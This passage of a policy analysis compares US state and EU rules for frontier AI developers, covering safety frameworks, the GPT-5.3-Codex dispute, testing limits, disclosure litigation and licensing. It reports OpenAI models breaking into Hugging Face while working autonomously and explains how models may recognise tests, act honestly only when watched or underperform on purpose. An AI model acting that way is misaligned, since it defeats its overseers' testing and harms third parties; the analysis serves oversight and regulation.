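On the most natural reading of SB 53, the fine-tuner has no duties, even if it strips out the model's safeguards. The law adds later fine-tuning to the original training run when it measures a *model*, so the modified model is still a frontier model. But a frontier *developer* is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, and the fine-tuner has added only one two-hundredth of what the original developer used. The original developer may know little about what happened to the model afterwards. Governor Hochul's memorandum of December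 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would have let a developer say so in an incident report on a model that an unaffiliated party had modified. The final RAISE Act has no such clause, though a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Keeping the definitions current

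California's Department of Technology must finish its first yearly review of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Companies can estimate training compute in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. The department can only recommend changes, so the existing thresholds stay until the legislature passes a bill.

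New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The office could probably decide by rule whether the compute another model uses to write practice problems counts as training compute, but if California decided differently, a company might be a frontier developer in one state but not the other. From 2028 the office can also recommend amendments in its yearly report. In the EU, the Commission itself has to keep the criteria up to date, according to Caputo.

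Officials also need to know which companies exist. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, which should help officials spot companies under common control. A company must file again if a frontier model changes owners. The office that handles registration will publish a list of registered companies and divide its running costs among them, which gives them a reason to complain about unregistered rivals.

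In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for registering models as well. Under a proposal that Hadfield, Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first made in 2023, developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained and tested each advanced model and what they knew about its risks, but they would not have to pass any test. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may legally work. The government could then halt a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration.

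Companies that register under New York's statute do not have to give any information about their models. Only large frontier developers have to register, so the start-up in the table would not appear on the state's list, and officials might first learn about its model from an incident report.

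## Should the law set the safety standard or hold companies to their own?

Once a company counts as a large frontier developer, its main duty under the state laws is to make a safety plan and follow it. California's SB 53 requires it to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The law lists the topics to cover, but the company decides what to say about them, and no official has to approve the result. Companies were already publishing such frameworks before the law required them. Twelve published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. California can now penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

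### What a framework has to describe

Four of the ten matters SB 53 lists concern the decision to release a model or use it heavily in-house. A developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before going ahead, and how it uses third parties to check them. A good answer would be a set of if-then promises. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it will not release the model until its filters have passed certain tests.

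The developer must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. Finally, it must explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, how the company revises the framework, and which internal arrangements ensure that staff follow it.

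The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each matter. It must set thresholds, but it can choose where to put them. The California Legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet two companies can both comply with documents that a reader would struggle to compare.

SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later, though the Attorney General might argue that the published version still bound the company. The law sets no test that the justification has to pass. The company may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what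 it removed and why, and it must keep the full information for five years.

### Four ways to write the duty

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping amateurs make a dangerous virus. It has at least four options.

| Design | What a company must do | How the state proves a breach | What happens when the technology changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific rule | Run a named test before release, and hold back any model that scores above a fixed mark | Compare the test records with the rule | Officials must rewrite the rule, and until they do, companies can pass an outdated test |
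| General principle | Keep the risk of biological misuse acceptably low | Show that the company's measures were not good enough, which takes expert staff | The duty still applies, but companies may not know what it now demands |
| Self-written plan | Choose its own tests and safeguards, publish them and follow them | Compare the company's conduct with its plan | The company revises its plan |
| Reasonable care | Take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take | Persuade a court, usually with expert witnesses, that a reasonable developer would have done more | The standard moves as good practice improves |

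Scholars call the self-written plan *management-based regulation*. In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that it suits industries where firms differ a lot and regulators cannot easily measure the result they want. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers build and release their models in different ways, and nobody can measure a company's success at preventing catastrophes by counting the ones that have not happened.

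Coglianese and Lazer used food safety as one of their examples. An American meat plant must work out where contamination could get in, set a limit for each point and monitor it. But federal inspectors can find the plant's plan inadequate and test the meat for bacteria. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable power to reject a framework, so it is an unusually light version of the design.

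SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write their own safety plans and to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling critical harm. In deciding whether a developer had taken that care, a court could have considered the quality of its plan, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models. A company with a weak plan could therefore have lost in court even if it had followed the plan fully. But no court had yet decided what reasonable care means when training a frontier model, so a company could have spent heavily on precautions without knowing whether they were enough.

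*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024), treated specific rules and general principles as two ends of a scale. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. The paper recommended starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. Regulators would write more specific rules as those practices became established. The recommendation was conditional on regulators closely supervising how companies apply the principles and urgently building up their own expertise.

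California adopted the flexibility but left out most of the supervision. No state agency is responsible for judging whether a framework's thresholds make sense. New York may come closer to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, because its new office can write further rules. In the EU, Article 55 serves as a general principle, and the Code of Practice provides the detail.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

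The first public dispute under SB 53 was complicated, even though a company's self-written plan should make a breach easy to prove. In theory, a court only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its published safety plan, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the plan required, and had therefore broken California's law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

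The argument is mostly about one row of a table. For models with High cybersecurity ability, one column requires safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. This applies to "large-scale internal deployment", so it concerns OpenAI's own use of the model more than the public release. That column contains no other condition. But the next column, which describes the danger, refers to models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

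OpenAI argued that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the autonomy in question, and should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

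The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A second table in the framework has a row on long-range autonomy, which already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has High ability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. This argument is not conclusive, because the second table lists only "potential" responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary written before the dispute, interpreted the cybersecurity row as the Midas Project did, but added the word "probably".

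OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also thin. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI did monitor its staff's use of the model, though not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI had little defence on the facts.

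California's SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act itself liberally, but it has no rule for interpreting a company's safety framework when the wording is unclear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, a company would gain much less from vague wording.

The argument resumed in July, after two of OpenAI's models, which had reportedly worked on their own for days, broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The later models' autonomy is weak evidence about the earlier model, so it does not settle the February claim. But the incident raised a bigger question about the framework's top level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until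 it had specified suitable safeguards.

One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the break-in, but he admitted that the phrase left room for dispute because it was unclear how severe the flaws had been. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. But in August it said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. So the framework's thresholds can affect what the company does, even though outsiders cannot easily tell when they apply.

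The claim under SB 53 may also rely on the wrong document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's framework under the California law, and describes the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. If the Frontier Governance Framework was already in force in February, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not in itself have broken the duty to comply with a framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is also looser. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to a model's capability, and its section on mitigations does not repeat the rule about misalignment safeguards for models with High cybersecurity ability.

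### What twelve companies have promised

The largest study of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention and needed exemplary detail for full marks. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

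The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

Companies did best on describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model: ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. The weakest areas were more fundamental:

- Hardly any framework sets out a way to look for kinds of risk that the company has not already listed. Nine companies scored zero on this and the other three scored no more than 10%.
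- No company says how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give a probability that it would tolerate.
- Few thresholds are measurable. Companies write of "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without saying how much is meaningful, and none sets a figure such as a maximum success rate for attempts to defeat its safeguards.
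- Plans for preventing a loss of control over a model are mostly descriptions of research. The median score here was 6%.
- No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

There are several reasons to interpret the scores cautiously. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so low marks were to be expected.

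A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company earns 20%. Companies could adopt risk officers, board committees and internal audits from banking now. In risk analysis, even the best practices together would earn only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may not exist yet.

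### Do binding promises reward vague ones?

Critics of the state laws object that a framework can satisfy them without being any good. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the laws necessary steps but says they do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Johnston called OpenAI's alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

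Binding companies to their promises could even make the promises worse. Imagine that one company promises 40 hours of outside testing for every model, and another promises "appropriate testing, with external input where useful". Both then release a model after an afternoon of in-house tests. The first company has clearly broken the law, but the second probably has not, so the first company's lawyer would advise it to make vaguer promises in future.

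There are some signs of this. OpenAI has a detailed framework and a looser one for legal purposes. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Both companies kept their more ambitious documents, which is better than deleting them, but moved their formal legal promises to separate ones.

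The law cannot explain most of the vagueness, however, because much of it predates the law. Companies like to keep their options open whether or not a state can fine them. In August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, xAI dropped specific thresholds from a draft of its framework. A model it had released the month before had hacking scores above those thresholds. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that even OpenAI's more detailed framework left the company free to do very little.

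One reply from defenders of the self-written plan is that publication lets outsiders compare companies and embarrass the worst. Once one company commits to a measure, its rivals also find it harder to call that measure impractical. But this argument is weakened by disagreement among graders. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted things like published safety research. A company can usually find a ranking in which it does well. SaferAI had also been publishing ratings since 2024, and the median was still far below the best existing practice.

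SB 53's ban on misleading statements is a better answer. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, wherever the statements appear. A company therefore cannot safely advertise an ambitious voluntary policy while following only its modest legal one. If OpenAI falsely said it was following its Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General could rely on this ban even if the document was not OpenAI's official framework. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI would presumably argue that its reading of an ambiguous sentence was both. The ban also does little about promises too vague to be false.

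The remaining argument for letting companies set their own standards is that everyone is still learning. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Letting companies write the first plans gives legislators a range of methods to choose from later. That is a good reason not to fix detailed rules for measuring risk today, but it does not justify leaving governance to each company, since other industries worked out how to handle governance long ago.

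ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards and judge each company's framework against them. A framework would have to cover five areas of risk, including hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. For each area, the company would have to explain why its tests are sufficient and state its thresholds as test results or model behaviour. The regulator would revise the standards periodically, drawing on what companies had shown to be feasible, but no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety.

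The requirement for measurable thresholds would help even if the regulator did nothing else, because a weak threshold that everyone can see is easier to criticise than a vague one. The ban on lowering safety margins is riskier, because an early standard that turned out to be needlessly strict might be very hard to undo. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as the science improves, but the regulator would have to show that the public was at least as well protected, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

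In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice must already give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The complaint that no law requires an adequate plan is therefore fair about American state laws but less fair about Europe.

### Did the companies write their own rules?

A more cynical explanation for the weak standard is that the industry wanted it. Companies invented the safety framework, and the California Legislature described it in its findings as an existing "industry best practice". Staff at leading developers also helped write the 2023 proposal that shaped the later debate.

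The lobbying record is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has since backed the New York and Illinois laws, which are stricter in places. So OpenAI did not get the law it asked for in California. But large developers fought hard against SB 1047, the stricter bill, and SB 53 then required them to keep promises of the kind they were already making.

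In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, and strengthen the cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". It had also just tightened its own security, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would lose less than its rivals if the law required the same of everyone.

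Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway. That seems right, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. The moat argument is also weaker while a framework is compulsory only for large frontier developers, though it would be stronger if a legislature extended the same duties to start-ups.

Companies know more about their models than legislators do, so shutting them out would produce worse rules. ARI says developers should give input on the rules but not write them, and OpenAI's request shows why. In it, OpenAI defined the incidents that companies would have to monitor as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition covers a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had already disclosed, but not a model that sabotages its developer's own safety research.

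## What must a company test and publish before it releases a model?

Suppose a large frontier developer starts training a model in January 2027, finishes in April, lets its staff use the model from May, and starts selling it in California and the European Union in September. The company doesn't need anyone's permission to launch, but it has legal duties during this process.

### From training to launch

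SB 53 covers the company from the day training starts, but does not require it to test the model during training. The EU is stricter at this stage. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. If it follows the Code of Practice, it also runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power.

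In April the company compares the finished model with the thresholds in its safety framework. One threshold might concern how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The company could ask one group of volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another group to do it with only a search engine, then have biologists score the plans. Volunteers can't safely make a real weapon, so the task has to be a harmless one that needs similar skills. SB 53 lets the company choose the task, the number of volunteers and the score that counts as dangerous.

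If the model crosses the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised in its framework. These might include a filter that blocks certain requests, identity checks on customers and tighter security for the model's weights.

Before staff start to use the model heavily in May, the company must review its test results and safeguards as its framework describes. It must also include any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use in its next summary for California's Office of Emergency Services. If it reports every three months and sent its last summary on 30 April, the state might not hear about the new model until the end of July.

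It is unclear what happens to these summaries. The California Legislature told the office to review companies' incident reports, but did not tell it to review the summaries on internal use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office's yearly public report has to cover only incidents.

The company must publish its transparency report by the September launch, or earlier if it first previews the model for a few chosen customers. The report is due by deployment, which SB 53 defines as making a model available to a third party for use. That includes a customer preview but not access for outside testers.

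None of the three state laws forbids a company from releasing a model after a bad final review, unless the company's own framework forbids it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the clause.

### The European duties

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. California has no equivalent rule about the quality of tests.

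The article is short, and the details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The independent experts who drafted the Code included Yoshua Bengio, as a chair, and Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 proposal for frontier regulation, as a vice-chair. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful large-scale manipulation of people. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

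A signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable. It first divides the risk into tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, with which safeguards, and why. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate what a model can do, users can find new ways to get more out of it, and safeguards can fail. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

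Say a company's third tier for biological risk begins when novices using the model complete 60% of a set of laboratory tasks. If they complete 50%, but the company has found that its tests often understate performance by 15 percentage points, it should treat the model as third-tier and apply the stronger safeguards. An American company could write the same rule into its framework, but SB 53 doesn't require a margin for this error.

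The Code still lets the company set the risk tiers and judge what level of risk is acceptable, but a regulator sees its reasoning. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, explaining how they identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The public may see much less, since signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In California, anyone can read the transparency report, but no state official receives the full analysis behind it.

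Providers have more time to bring older models into compliance. The deadline for models released before August 2025 is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET explains that signatories face less paperwork and less legal uncertainty. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent were not on the list either. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

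### What a test can prove

Both systems rely on tests, which are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to guide a novice through the laboratory procedure might have succeeded with a better prompt, an extra tool or some fine-tuning.

Testing safeguards has a similar problem. If testers try 1,000 times to get past a filter and never succeed, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, since testers would have about a 5% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row at that rate. A million similar attempts after release would then succeed 3,000 times on average. This assumes that the testers are as skilled as the attackers, but they may be less skilled.

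Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests, so pre-release testing could also miss dangerous abilities.

Suppose a model deceives its users in 2% of difficult situations, but recognises 80% of the test situations as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers will see deception in only 0.4% of cases, so the model would meet a limit of 0.5%, even though its rate of deception in real use would be four times that limit.

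A model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would have anyway, so recognising a test doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. Recognition is a bigger problem for tests of honesty than for tests of ability. A model can pass an honesty test by being honest only while it is being tested. To hide an ability, it would have to underperform on purpose, which testers can try to detect by fine-tuning it to perform as well as it can.

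When a legal duty depends on test results, a court can establish whether a company ran the test it promised and whether the model scored below the limit, but neither fact shows that the model is safe. A fixed pass mark may even do harm if companies keep training a model until it passes, because this could teach the model to recognise the test. It makes more sense to treat a good result as evidence that the company took care, and to give it less weight if the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

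The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to try to prevent models from deceiving evaluators or underperforming on purpose, and to set a safety margin that allows for tests that miss something. SB 53 has no such requirement. A simple addition would be to make companies disclose how often a model appeared to recognise its tests and whether its behaviour changed when it did. Companies could also compare the test results with how the model behaves after release, though this would be too late to inform the launch.

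Testing has risks of its own, as OpenAI found when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face.

### What the public gets to read

Every frontier developer's transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output (such as text or images), intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, but a reader can't tell from these whether the model is dangerous.

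A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did for that model to follow its framework. A company can meet the duty with a system card, the long technical document that developers often publish alongside a model.

A company could also meet the duty by publishing very little. For example, its report could read: "We assessed biological, cyber and control risks under our framework. The model stayed below our thresholds. One outside organisation tested it for two days. We applied our standard safeguards." This seems to contain every summary that SB 53 requires of a company with nothing else to report. It leaves out the scores, the number of trials, how intensively the testers probed the model and what they were unable to test. The law encourages companies to match or exceed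 the industry's best practice in these reports, but does not require it.

The company can redact the report on the same grounds as its framework. Some redactions are clearly sensible, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to explain nerve agents would help people who want to make them. But the company first decides what to remove, and SB 53 does not provide for an official to check the redactions before publication.

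SB 53 therefore relies heavily on its ban on materially false or misleading statements. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts a statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest belief is not enough if no sensible developer would have held it.

The limits of testing give a company a defence only if it is open about them. A company might report that its model "showed no dangerous biological ability". If its tests were thorough but missed something, the exception should protect it. But if the testers had warned managers that the model kept remarking that it was in a test, and the company left that out, California's Attorney General could argue that the omission made the sentence misleading and that relying on the result was unreasonable.

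### xAI's challenge to compulsory disclosure

In the United States, companies can also argue that the Constitution protects them from having to publish such information. The main test case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It applies to developers of any size that offer a system to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how much data they contain, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether it includes personal information.

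Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company claims that the law takes its property, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation. A trade secret can count as property, and it loses its value once everyone knows it. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the claim depends on how much detail the law demands. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted quite general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle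 to show that it has to reveal anything valuable.

xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California's lawyers say that the company has not identified a single secret it would have to publish, and xAI has itself posted a summary that names only broad groups of data. The company's best point is about timing. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022, and a company that chose its data then had less reason to expect that it would have to disclose it. SB 53 is much less exposed to this claim, because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

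The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, but courts give the government more leeway to regulate commercial speech, such as product labels. Whether courts uphold a rule that makes AI companies publish information may depend on which of three tests they apply.

| Test | What California would have to show | Who favours it |
| --- | --- | --- |
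| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law that fits it tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Judge Jesus Bernal, who applied it in the first ruling |
| Relaxed review | That the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |

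On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information.

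California's win was narrow. Bernal also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to. He rejected the vagueness claim only on the evidence so far.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reported. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the court rules.

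Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the appeals court adopted strict scrutiny, its reasoning could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. The article quotes a spokesperson for ARI, which supports California in the case, who thought xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that a win would have serious consequences.

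Supporters of the law compare the summary to a list of ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argues that the state is only asking what kinds of data a company used and where they came from, as people might ask about any product. Even a free-speech organisation took California's side. The brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues that courts should be less strict when reviewing laws that help accurate information about products reach the public.

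The comparison with ingredients fits training data better than safety frameworks. A list of sources is a set of facts, but a framework also contains a company's opinions about which dangers are serious and how much precaution is enough. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X, another of Musk's companies, in its challenge to a California law that made social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court held that this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 might be vulnerable even if California wins the current case. But the state would have a stronger interest to defend, since preventing mass deaths matters more than helping people choose a chatbot. The ban on misleading statements should be safer still, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading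 commercial speech.

### Should companies need approval before release?

Under a licensing system, a company would have to convince an official that its model was safe enough before releasing it. Drug companies already have to do this for new drugs. If the evidence were unclear, the company would have to wait, whereas SB 53 lets it launch.

Requiring a license before release would ease the competitive pressure to cut testing, since no company could launch a model until an official approved it. The case for licensing is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023.

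If models had to be licensed, the official who approved them would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as the company. A drug regulator can look at trials of thousands of patients, but nobody has an equivalent for a rare catastrophe. The official could never approve a model if they demanded proof of safety, and approving models because they passed the tests might give the public false confidence. Licensing could still help if the official chose the tests, or approved a model in stages, starting with a small group of users. Companies would also have to get a license before they used a model internally.

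Delaying a release can do harm, including to safety. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, but they cannot use it until it is approved. Rivals may also develop better models during a three-month review.

Licensing would also favour large companies, which can afford to wait for revenue and may have better access to the people who set the criteria. It would also give officials power over companies that they have other reasons to reward or punish. The Pentagon, for example, dropped Anthropic over its limits on military use, and few people would want a dispute like that to affect whether a model gets a licence.

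Events in Washington in 2026 make these worries more concrete. The advocacy group ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but its plan for federal legislation gives no examples. Other sources support a narrower claim.

In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered a compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models "after they've been proven safe", though no test can prove that a model is safe. The order that followed in June let companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also had agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

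Some limits on access were not voluntary. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release*.

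In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest AI models, but a White House official said it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if officials make requests that companies feel unable to refuse.

There is good evidence that the administration restricted access to particular models, and at least one of those restrictions was an order. The reports do not show that it regularly stops releases altogether.

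ARI's argument about the criteria is stronger. The White House finished its voluntary framework for vetting models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In a public-records lawsuit, the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 records it had on the framework (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). The White House also largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to large companies, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

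Informal requests from officials have most of the drawbacks of licensing without its safeguards. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. An informal request comes with none of these, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted because a model was dangerous or for some other reason.

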